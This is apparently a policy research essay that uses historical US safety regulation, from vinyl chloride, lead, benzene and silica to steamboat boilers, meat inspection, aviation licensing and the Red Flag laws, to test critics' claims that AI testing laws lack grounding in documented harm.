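The deaths showed that vinyl chloride was dangerous but not that 1 ppm was the right limit, because nobody knew how much gas the men had breathed, except that it was probably a great deal. OSHA took its evidence about lower levels from animals. Four days after it set an emergency limit of 50 ppm, a laboratory working for the industry reported the same liver cancer in mice exposed to that level. None of the experts who testified could identify a safe level, so OSHA chose 1 ppm, roughly the lowest level that instruments could reliably detect.

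Manufacturers replied that people might be less sensitive than rodents, because otherwise an epidemic of cancer should already have appeared. Dow had found no angiosarcoma in the medical records it had for its vinyl chloride workers, most of whom had worked under its 50 ppm guideline since about 1960. OSHA answered that cancer takes many years to develop and that about three-quarters of the workers with the longest exposure had not yet been traced. The industry's laboratory had found liver tumours in 13 of the 36 mice it examined after exposure to 50 ppm. The court accepted OSHA's reasoning "from mouse to man", even though the evidence suggested, but did not prove, a danger at low levels.

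Predictions of the cost were also uncertain. A Labor Department consultant estimated that the price of vinyl chloride would rise by about 4% if its makers had to cut exposure to 2 to 5 ppm, but by about 72% if they had to cut it to an undetectable level. Companies said 1 ppm was impossible. But Goodrich told OSHA that it had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months, and the judges remarked that the industry needed more faith in its own technology.

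Complying with OSHA's vinyl chloride rule cost much less than expected. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) compares forecasts with outcomes for several OSHA rules, including this one. Manufacturers seem to have spent about a quarter of the roughly $1 billion forecast. Some requirements may still not have been worth their cost. Union Carbide petitioned OSHA to amend the rule after it took effect, arguing that parts of it were unnecessary and costly. The result for one rule also can't show that AI testing would cost less than its opponents predict.

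### Lead in petrol

Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 to make engines run better. By the early 1970s nobody disputed that lead was poisonous, but it was much harder to prove that lead from car exhausts was poisoning anyone. People also took in lead from food, and severe poisoning in young children came mainly from old paint. Lead in the blood has the same effect whatever its source, so doctors could not tell how much of a child's illness came from petrol.

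The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". After proposing limits on lead in petrol in 1972, EPA gave up trying to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that was dangerous and based its case on how much petrol added to the total lead people absorbed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a court order forcing the agency to decide. In November 1973 EPA told refiners to reduce lead over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon.

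Makers of the lead additive sued over the EPA's rule to lower the lead content of gasoline, and in December 1974 a D.C. Circuit panel struck it down by two votes to one. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, a commentary from early 1975, warned that the ruling demanded "a high quantum of proof". The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

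The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least show that harm was probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright rejected both tests. He pointed out that a hurricane can endanger a town and still miss it, so a law against endangering people allows officials to act before anyone is hurt. He also held that danger depends on how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a small chance of a very serious harm can justify a rule, as can a large chance of a lesser one.

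Advocates of AI testing reason in the same way about catastrophes, but the ruling gives them only limited support. EPA had found a "significant" risk to city children from a substance already known to be toxic, rather than relying on a small chance of disaster, and it phased the lead out gradually. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) noted how deeply the judges disagreed, and EPA would have lost if one of them had voted differently.

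Judge Wright contrasted the petrol provision with another part of the same act, which was stricter about when EPA could begin regulating. Before setting national limits for an air pollutant, EPA had to find that the pollutant actually had an "adverse effect" on health or welfare. But the limits then had to include "an adequate margin of safety", so they had to be tighter than the proven harm alone would require. The critics' premise therefore fits only the first step of that procedure.

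In 1977 Congress relaxed the first half too, rewriting several sections of the Clean Air Act so that EPA could regulate pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. By then legislators had seen how the precautionary reading worked in practice, and they extended it.

Both parts of the law remain in dispute. Law360's *DC Circ. Preserves Biden-Era EPA Soot Rule* reports that the D.C. Circuit refused the Trump administration's request to vacate tighter national limits on soot. Chemnick's *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (2026) describes a challenge by environmental and health groups to EPA's withdrawal of its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public.

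After the lead rule, the petroleum industry came to favour another additive, MTBE, as a replacement for lead. MTBE reduced smog, but by the end of the 1990s it had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater. McGarity (2019), in *MTBE*, counts five points at which EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the damage. A rule against one danger can push companies towards another that nobody has studied as closely. This is a reason to test substitutes too, but it also shows that precaution has its own risks.

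### Benzene and "significant risk"

Benzene is an ingredient of petrol and many industrial chemicals. Doctors had long known that high levels could cause fatal blood disease, and by the mid-1970s studies had also linked it to leukaemia. In 1977 government researchers reported at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. OSHA responded by cutting the workplace exposure limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm.

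OSHA had little evidence about what happened to workers exposed to benzene at 10 ppm or below. It relied instead on a general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to assume that no level is safe unless someone proves otherwise and to set the lowest limit that industry can feasibly meet. OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment and around $200 million in the first year of operation. By its figures, only 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. The cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in part of the oil industry.

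The industry sued and won in the U.S. Supreme Court, where five of the nine justices voted against the rule in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). Justice John Paul Stevens, whose opinion three others largely joined, wrote that OSHA first had to show that long-term workplace exposure at the existing limit of 10 ppm more likely than not posed a "significant risk". OSHA could not leave it to companies to prove that a lower level was safe.

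Stevens illustrated the test with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant and act. He left OSHA to decide which risks between these two were significant. The agency did not have to wait for deaths, calculate an exact probability or reach scientific certainty, he added, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

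An industry witness calculated that existing exposure would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is surprisingly close to the upper number. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant, but it rejected the calculation and said that nobody could quantify the benefits precisely. It lost largely because it had not tried to show how great the risk was.

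Four justices dissented in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, and one of them, Marshall, accused the majority of ignoring the plain meaning of the act. Of the justices who voted against OSHA, Lewis Powell would also have required a reasonable relation between costs and benefits, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. The Supreme Court declined to require that comparison when it upheld OSHA's cotton dust standard the following year.

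In 1987 OSHA again issued a limit of 1 ppm for benzene, this time with numerical estimates of the risk. It estimated that 45 years of exposure would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers at 10 ppm, and 10 extra deaths per 1,000 at 1 ppm. Even the lower figure is ten times Stevens's example of a risk that could justify action. OSHA did not set a lower limit because it had to consider what employers could feasibly achieve.

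These figures are far higher than the industry witness's, partly because OSHA assumed a full career at the legal limit, while many workers in the earlier record breathed much less. Both sides also had to extrapolate from old cases in which exposure was high and poorly measured. The new figures were reasoned estimates, since nobody had counted such deaths among workers exposed to 1 ppm.

The test also stopped some rules. In the 1980s OSHA considered lowering dust limits in mills that process cottonseed. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, medical experts agreed that the dust was biologically active and recommended monitoring workers' health. But OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce. So the courts required more than a suspicion of harm, but they didn't require OSHA to count deaths at the exposure level it wanted to prohibit.

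### What it means to build on documented harm

In all three cases, the substance had already made people ill or killed them before the agency acted. The critics are right about that, and it distinguishes these rules from a rule about engineered pandemics or runaway AI, which have no known victims. But their premise is wrong if it means that officials regulated only the harm they had documented. The 1 ppm limit for vinyl chloride was based on evidence from mice, although the known deaths were among heavily exposed workers. Lead had poisoned children who ate paint, but EPA restricted it in petrol. Benzene had caused leukaemia at high levels, but OSHA had to estimate its effects at lower ones.

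EPA's rules in general deal with uncertainty more often than the premise suggests. *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney et al., 2024) searched for American agencies whose work might hold lessons for AI regulation, and EPA ranked first. Several of the paper's measures count words in the rulebook, such as terms for risk and uncertainty, which can't show how well an agency handles either. But the experts interviewed for the paper also pointed out that many EPA rules concern highly uncertain or infrequent risks, such as pollutants that might cause cancer. There were only five interviews, but the court records are consistent with what the experts said.

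By this looser standard, some AI rules would have a basis similar to that of the chemical rules. Attackers have already used AI agents to break into computer systems, so a test for more advanced hacking ability would extrapolate from an existing harm. A test for help with biological weapons would have to extrapolate further. Like an animal study, it relies on a substitute for the real danger, but a toxicologist can vary the dose, count the tumours and repeat the experiment in another species. When OSHA set its limit for vinyl chloride, it had evidence of cancer in rats, mice and hamsters as well as people. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of a dose, and no past attack they can use to check whether a high score predicts a real attack.

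## Measured effects of EPA and OSHA rules

The critics' fourth premise also depends on EPA and OSHA rules having worked. On the whole they probably did, but researchers argued for decades over whether OSHA prevented any injuries, and the largest estimates of lives saved by either agency come from models.

### A lottery for inspections in California

The effect of a safety inspection is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where someone has complained or been hurt, and those workplaces tend to have more injuries than others whatever the inspector does. But between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Each comparison firm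 was in the same industry and region, and if several qualified, the researchers used the one closest in number of employees.

After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The real effects could be much smaller, since the 95% confidence intervals extend down to about 2% for injuries and 8% for costs. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also found no loss of jobs or sales, but their sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8%.

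Levine called this a randomised controlled trial, but a Department of Labor review rates its causal evidence as only "moderate". The researchers never had the list from which the state picked firms, so they built the comparison group themselves. That group may have included firms that the state picked but inspectors never visited. The two groups had similar injury records before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

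The savings estimates warrant more caution than the injury figures. Levine estimated that each inspection saved roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, and that state and federal inspections together might save $22 billion a year. The $22 billion figure assumes that all of the roughly 97,000 inspections a year are as effective as California's random ones, but about half of the 97,000 are responses to accidents or complaints.

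### Why other studies found less

Earlier researchers often found no significant effect. Viscusi (1979), in *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, compared industries between 1972 and 1975 and detected no significant effect on injuries, which he thought unsurprising given OSHA's low fines. Viscusi (1986), in *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation, 1973-1983*, used data up to 1983 and found a modest fall in injuries that kept people off work, but the result did not hold for other measures of risk.

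In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, Gray and Mendeloff (2002) followed individual factories instead of whole industries. An inspection that ended in a fine seemed to reduce injuries by about 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. They tested several explanations for the decline, but none fully accounted for it.

Some of the disagreement comes from how OSHA chose its targets. Gray (1986), in *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity*, found that the agency concentrated on industries that were doing badly, which can make inspections look useless or even harmful. When researchers corrected for the possibility that inspectors chose factories whose injuries were rising, the three estimates in Gray and Mendeloff's paper became 22%, 15% and about 7%. Inspections can also look more effective than they are, because a factory that has just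 had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection.

Another problem is that inspectors often find that a company has failed to log injuries and order it to keep better records, so reported injuries can rise while real ones fall. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, and reported injury rates at very large factories more than doubled. Levine and his colleagues avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims, because an inspection gives a company no new reason to record those differently.

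Federal OSHA also used a lottery to assign inspections among some of the country's most hazardous workplaces. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the research, covers 13,251 of these workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced injuries involving days away from work by 3%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were.

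*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied the same lottery and estimated that an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The researchers had committed in advance to the analysis behind the 3% estimate, which guards against choosing a method because it gives a flattering result. The 9% estimate is closer to the effect of an inspection itself.

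OSHA also sent inspectors to workplaces whose injury rates exceeded a cutoff, so researchers can compare workplaces just above it with those just below. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, made this comparison and found about 20% fewer injuries. The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) used both a lottery and a cutoff and found no significant effect with either method. When Li and Singleton used only the one year of data behind the department's cutoff study, their effect also largely disappeared.

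| Study | Comparison | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi, 1972–75 | Industries with more and less enforcement | None detected |
| Gray and Mendeloff, 1979–98 | Factories with and without an inspection that led to a fine | Down 15%, then 8%, then 1% |
| Levine and colleagues, 1996–2006 | Randomly inspected Californian firms and matched firms | Down 9.4% |
| Arnold Ventures, 2001–10 | Workplaces chosen and not chosen in a federal lottery | Down 3%, not quite significant |
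| Johnson and colleagues, same lottery | Effect of an actual inspection | Down 9% |
| Li and Singleton | Workplaces just above and below a cutoff | Down about 20% |
| Department of Labor, 2016 | A lottery and a cutoff | No significant change |

The most reasonable reading seems to be that inspections reduce injuries by between 3% and 10% per inspected workplace. Cochrane's *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a review of 23 studies published up to January 2013, concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but probably not in the short term. It rated the evidence low to very low in quality.

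Cochrane found no study that measured workers' exposure to chemicals. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the critics' premise, because many of OSHA's best-known rules aim to prevent cancers that appear decades later, and injury records can't show whether a limit on vinyl chloride prevented any. The studies also measure the effect of inspections rather than of the rules themselves. If a company guards a machine because an inspector might come, injuries fall in the comparison group too, so the studies miss that benefit of the rule.

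### Deaths avoided by cleaner air

EPA's 2011 assessment of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments gives far larger figures. The agency's page *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020* estimates that the amendments would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020 alone. An archived version of the page, *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act*, puts that year's benefits at almost $2 trillion and direct compliance costs at $65 billion.

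EPA's estimates come from models, and they are also forecasts, because EPA published them nine years before 2020. *Valuing the Clean Air Act* (Holladay 2011) describes the method. The study starts with how polluters respond to the rules and calculates how much those responses reduce pollution. Further models then estimate how much cleaner air improves health and what that improvement is worth in dollars. An error at any step affects the final estimate. Nobody could identify any of the 230,000 people individually, so even the Clean Air Act's benefits could not meet a demand for documented cases.

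Avoided deaths make up about 85% of the benefits, or roughly $7 million per death avoided. The finding that the law was worth its cost is more certain than the exact numbers. Even if EPA had overstated the number of avoided deaths tenfold, the benefits would still be about $470 billion, seven times the cost.

Economists have also tested clean air rules without this chain of models. Under the 1970 act, factories faced stricter controls in counties where pollution exceeded a federal limit. Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone found that particle pollution and infant deaths both fell faster in those counties between 1971 and 1972. A 1% fall in particles was associated with about a 0.5% fall in infant mortality. But when they and Carlos Dobkin studied adults, they found that the air had become cleaner but saw little evidence of fewer deaths. That result counts against EPA's estimate, which consists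 almost entirely of adult deaths, although a comparison over a short period could easily miss the effects of breathing dirty air for a lifetime.

The fall in blood lead is the closest thing to a direct measurement of these rules' effects. In a national health survey, the average American's blood lead dropped from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead in petrol. Estimating how much of that drop came from petrol still requires a model.

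### Which firms gained

Even if the rules worked, they may have helped some companies at the expense of others. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas tested this on American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978 in *Predation through Regulation* (a 1985 working paper that became a journal article in 1987). They reasoned that a rule can favour a firm if it costs competitors more to obey, or if officials enforce it harder against those competitors. They expected large, unionised firms in the "Frostbelt" (the Northeast and Midwest) to gain over small, non-union firms in the "Sunbelt" (the South and West).

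They measured the weight of regulation in each industry by its OSHA fines and its spending on pollution control. Then they estimated how regulation affected wages and profits, and whether the effect varied with the size of the industry's plants, its unionisation and its location. For wages, their result was:

effect of regulation = −12.39 + 0.0345 × workers per plant + 0.0917 × % unionised + 0.1526 × % in the Frostbelt

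The sign of each estimate matters more than its units. The average industry had 111 workers per plant, 44% of them unionised, and 43% of its jobs in the Frostbelt. Its estimated wage effect is about +2, so regulation slightly raised wages. If the same industry had no jobs in the Frostbelt, the estimate would be −4.5, meaning regulation lowered wages. The table shows the effects on wages and profits when one feature changes and the other two stay at their averages.

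| Feature that changes | Wages: at zero | Wages: at maximum | Profits: at zero | Profits: at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant size | −1.78 | +5.57 | −0.146 | −0.056 |
| Unionisation | −2.03 | +6.22 | −0.193 | +0.131 |
| Share in the Frostbelt | −4.51 | +9.88 | −0.128 | +0.078 |

Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised Frostbelt firms were "clearly gaining wealth" at the expense of their rivals. Their figures support this more strongly for unionisation and location than for size. Regulation reduced profits even in the industries with the largest plants, though by less than in those with the smallest. Workers may have received the gain as higher wages, as Bartel and Thomas suggest, or the profit data may have been too poor to reveal it.

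The method also relies on fines as a rough substitute for what companies spent on safety. Its data describe whole industries, so the transfer from one firm to another can only be inferred. The paper also found that OSHA enforced its rules more heavily per worker against small firms, but that this bias had almost disappeared by 1978.

These results do not establish "predation", which by Bartel and Thomas's definition requires harm to consumers as well as to competitors. That would mean the rules did more harm than good overall. Bartel and Thomas did not test this and called their argument "incomplete", but they cited several studies that had found few benefits. The later evidence on inspections and clean air weakens that part of their case. The results also do not show that any company sought the rules as a means of predation, which Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture would require.

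The findings still weaken the contrast critics draw with AI regulation. EPA and OSHA responded to real deaths, yet their rules appear to have shifted money towards established firms. The state AI laws have revenue thresholds, which make them easier on small companies than the rules Bartel and Thomas studied.

### How long OSHA standards take

OSHA took only months to restrict vinyl chloride in 1974, but it has rarely moved so quickly since. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months, ranging from 15 months to 19 years. The slowest, on scaffolds for construction workers, began in 1977 and finished in 1996. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reports that OSHA took 50% longer than EPA.

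Officials and experts gave GAO three main reasons why OSHA takes so long to issue standards: more required procedures since 1980, changing priorities, and courts that demand more evidence from OSHA than from most agencies. Before issuing a standard, OSHA has to show that companies in each affected industry can meet it and afford it. To gather this evidence, OSHA has to visit worksites, usually only where the employer agrees. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year.

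Much of this delay is avoidable. When Congress or a court set a timetable, OSHA finished standards in an average of four years and seven months. The law also allows emergency standards, but as of 2012 OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence too hard to assemble.

A rule that takes years to issue can still be effective. OSHA took more than 12 years to issue its 1989 rule requiring employers to fit devices that keep heavy machinery switched off while someone cleans or repairs it. The agency later credited the rule with a 55% fall in machinery deaths at ten steel companies between 1990 and 1997. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but if the rule caused even half of that fall, it would have saved some of the workers who died during those 12 years.

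If OSHA had started work on a standard when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and moved at its average pace, it would have finished in November 2026.

### Silica dust

Cutting stone or concrete releases fine silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause lung cancer and kidney disease. OSHA first limited workers' exposure in 1971. In 1974, federal health researchers recommended a stricter limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, according to *After 45 Years Deadly Silica Rule Finalized* by POGO, a group that investigates government failures. OSHA began work on a new standard in 1997. The White House budget office then held the draft for more than two years before releasing it in August 2013, according to *Rulemaking History and Timeline*, a chronology on a silica safety website.

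OSHA finally adopted the 50-microgram silica limit in March 2016. The rule halved the permitted level in most workplaces and cut it by four-fifths in construction and shipyards, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Forty two years later OSHA OKs rule protecting workers from silica*. Industry groups had called the rule a job-killer that would cost far more than OSHA expected.

Estimates of the deaths during the delay differ roughly tenfold. In 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee that OSHA estimated the stricter limit would prevent 60 deaths a year, and that nearly 2,500 people would have died unnecessarily by 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2017) reports OSHA's projection that the final rule would prevent 642 deaths a year. At that rate, the total for the 42 years from 1974 to 2016 would be about 27,000. This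 is probably an overestimate, because silica disease develops slowly and a limit adopted in 1974 would have taken years to reach its full effect. Both totals are projections, but even the lower one is more than a hundred times the death toll at Donora.

Doctors knew long before 1974 that silica killed people, so ignorance doesn't explain most of this delay. POGO blames industry influence, bureaucracy and politics. The case is therefore better evidence that documented harm isn't enough to produce a rule, as the Cuyahoga's earlier fires also suggested. It is weaker evidence of the danger of waiting for proof than it seems. OSHA is still working on a standard for heat, which has long killed outdoor workers. It held hearings in the summer of 2025, and AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, reports that the government's current timetable puts final action in October 2027.

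## Safety rules that came before harm or at an industry's request

EPA and OSHA mostly regulated dangers that had already killed people, usually over industry's objections, so their record can't show how well rules work when lawmakers act before any harm occurs or when companies ask for them. If the critics are right, such rules should tend to do badly, because a rule written before anyone is harmed may restrict something harmless, and a rule that companies want may serve only the companies. Other safety laws, some much older, allow a rough check of this prediction.

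### Steamboat boilers, 1838 to 1871

Steamboat boilers killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848, according to an estimate cited in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994). Yet Congress passed no safety law until 1838. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, lists the obstacles: boat owners objected, people disagreed about why boilers burst, and legislators doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property.

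Congress did agree to pay for research. After an explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. One historian considers this the first federal grant for science. The researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including one that water inside an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings, since the institute printed only 500 copies of the report outside its own journal.

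The *Moselle* disaster finally led to a weak law in 1838. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, whose only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. The act didn't require a pressure test, and a visual check reveals little about whether a boiler will burst. The act did make an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

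*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, says that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. That figure seems too high. The data in Langlois and colleagues' paper imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) in all of 1852, though accidents elsewhere may explain some of the gap. The 1852 act required boilers to be tested every year at one and a half times their working pressure, capped working pressure, and required licences for pilots and engineers. The president now appointed nine supervising inspectors, according to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*.

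Langlois and colleagues found a large difference between these two laws, though some accounts treat both as failures. They estimated the rate of boiler explosions on the western rivers per mile travelled by a passenger or crew member. The rate had been falling since the 1820s as boatbuilders improved their machinery, and the 1838 act had no detectable effect on it. After 1852 it dropped well below the earlier trend. In 1853 there were 2.2 explosions per billion person-miles, when the trend predicted 9.5. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a rate of 2.2 against a predicted 3.7.

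The researchers also repeated the analysis as if the law had passed in 1848 or 1850, and the effect disappeared. This makes it less likely that the effect came from an improvement already under way before the law. But better pumps and gauges were spreading at about the same time and may explain part of it. The paper is a first draft and covers only explosions, not fires or collisions.

Part of the industry helped shape the law that worked. Eastern shipowners tended to oppose the 1852 bill, but western owners wanted the government to pay for inspections and license engineers. At the owners' urging, Congress also removed a provision that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The law therefore benefited owners, though less than it benefited their passengers.

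Even a good rule needs enforcement. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, a steamboat with a badly patched boiler and far too many passengers, exploded near Memphis. It was carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers just released from Confederate prisons, and more than 1,700 died. A strict inspector applying the existing law would have stopped the boat because of its boiler. In 1871 Congress put the inspectors under a single national service and let them limit the number of passengers. The Coast Guard does this work today.

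### Food, drugs and meat in 1906

On 30 June 1906, President Theodore Roosevelt signed one law on the purity of food and drugs and another on meat inspection. Campaigners had pressed for a food and drug law for years, and the government chemist Harvey Wiley had fed preservatives such as borax to young volunteers to see whether they fell ill. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants, and the public's disgust won votes for the laws in Congress.

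The Pure Food and Drug Act punished false labels and adulteration, but it didn't require companies to show that a product was safe before selling it. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not forbid false claims that a medicine cured cancer, provided the label was truthful about the contents. Congress banned fraudulent claims a year later, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to deceive. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress first required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

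The largest meatpackers opposed federal inspection until the scandal hurt their sales. They then saw that a government stamp could restore buyers' confidence, and supported the law after winning concessions. Senator Albert Beveridge's original plan would have charged packers for the inspections and put dates on canned meat. The final version made taxpayers pay and left out the dates. The historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that the large packers had welcomed the law because its standards were harder on small competitors.

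The public could have benefited from the law even if Kolko is right about small packers. Shoppers could not see inside a slaughterhouse, so they benefited if inspectors kept diseased animals out of the food supply. It is harder to establish how much safer the law made meat. For most of the twentieth century, inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which can't detect bacteria. The government began to require routine testing for bacteria in 1996, three years after contaminated hamburgers killed four children.

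### Aviation companies ask for federal rules

The 1926 Air Commerce Act comes closest to what AI companies say they want, a federal safety law that helps a young industry win public trust. The FAA (2012), today's aviation regulator, writes that President Coolidge signed it "at the urging of aviation industry leaders". The act's first rules required licences for pilots, mechanics and aircraft in interstate commerce, and the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* reports that anyone who failed to apply faced a $500 fine.

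Harm also came before regulation in aviation. In 1922, according to TIME's *Dangerous Gypsies*, established companies flew about 600 aircraft and had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Freelance "gypsy" pilots flew about as many aircraft, often old military machines bought cheaply, and had 122 accidents, which injured 100 people. The industry's trade association published these figures while asking Congress for a law. Its members competed with the freelancers, and licensing would be harder for a pilot with one old plane than for a company with its own repair shop.

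But the companies were probably right about the danger. Government figures for the second half of 1929, as reported by TIME, imply that someone who flew 10,000 miles a year could expect to die in a crash in the 106th year of flying on scheduled flights, but in the 37th year on other flights. In this case, raising rivals' costs was compatible with protecting passengers.

Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". In *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, Downs considers this not quite accurate, because manufacturers distrusted each other and often could not agree on what to ask for. Hoover also helped to organise the industry's demand for regulation. In *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, Lee (2012) describes how he prompted companies to work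 out solutions through their trade associations, which would then carry them out with the government.

The closeness between regulator and industry caused trouble. The U.S. Congress's *Air Commerce Act* (1926) made it the commerce secretary's duty "to foster air commerce", so the same department had to promote flying and police it. The act also required the department to publish the causes of accidents. Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, recounts that the department released detailed reports at first, but switched to publishing only statistics twice a year after the industry objected.

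After a fatal crash in January 1930, airline employees destroyed the wreckage with permission from a Commerce Department inspector, who explained, "We are trying to sell aviation to the public." The secretary of commerce admitted to senators that his department had told airlines why their planes crashed, but it had not told the families of the dead. The policy changed only after a crash in March 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach.

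The later career of William MacCracken, the first regulator, also supports the critics. He helped write the act before he ran the new aviation office. In 1930, after returning to private law practice, he chaired meetings with the large airlines about who would get the government's air mail routes. Most of the contracts went to three companies, and smaller operators complained of favouritism. MacCracken refused to testify to a Senate investigation, and Congress held him in contempt.

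It is hard to tell how much safer the 1926 act made flying. The figures in TIME's *Safety Upstairs* begin in 1933, seven years after the law passed. From then until 1938, the airlines flew between 10 and 22 million passenger miles for each passenger killed, with no clear improvement, and then 82 million in 1939. Congress had replaced the regulator in 1938, but one good year isn't enough to show that the change was responsible. With the airlines' support, the 1938 law also gave the government control over who could run an airline, which the 1926 act had not done. George Stigler later cited this power as an example of regulation serving an industry. Amodei cites aviation as a model for testing AI, but Congress might likewise follow an AI testing law with rules that serve the industry.

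### Britain's Red Flag laws

Opponents of early regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag to warn riders and drivers of horses. In 1878 Parliament made the flag optional and shortened the distance to 20 yards. The law required someone to walk ahead until 1896, when the speed limit rose to 14 miles an hour.

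The law was partly a response to existing problems. Steam engines weighing up to 14 tons were already using narrow lanes, and members of Parliament mentioned fatal accidents. But they had little evidence about which precautions would help. They debated whether the man with the flag should walk 60 or 100 yards ahead, and whether that should be a minimum or a maximum. One member thought an engine going ten miles an hour would obstruct London traffic less than one going two.

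Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies lobbied for the restrictions, which strictly limited a new competitor but did not apply to them. They could raise the competitor's costs without paying anything themselves, which makes this the clearest case of predatory regulation in the group.

Many writers blame the law for Britain's loss of its early lead in motor vehicles to France, Germany and the United States, and it probably did some damage, because a light car that had to follow a pedestrian was of little use. But German inventors built the first practical petrol cars only in the mid-1880s, so the law can't have delayed British versions by much more than ten years. It may also have discouraged earlier work on lighter steam vehicles, though nobody can measure that effect. Its worst defect was that Parliament wrote it for heavy traction engines and kept applying it to one-ton cars.

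### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking all researchers to hold off on two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, so the risk was hypothetical in the critics' sense, and the scientists were asking for limits that would hurt their own work.

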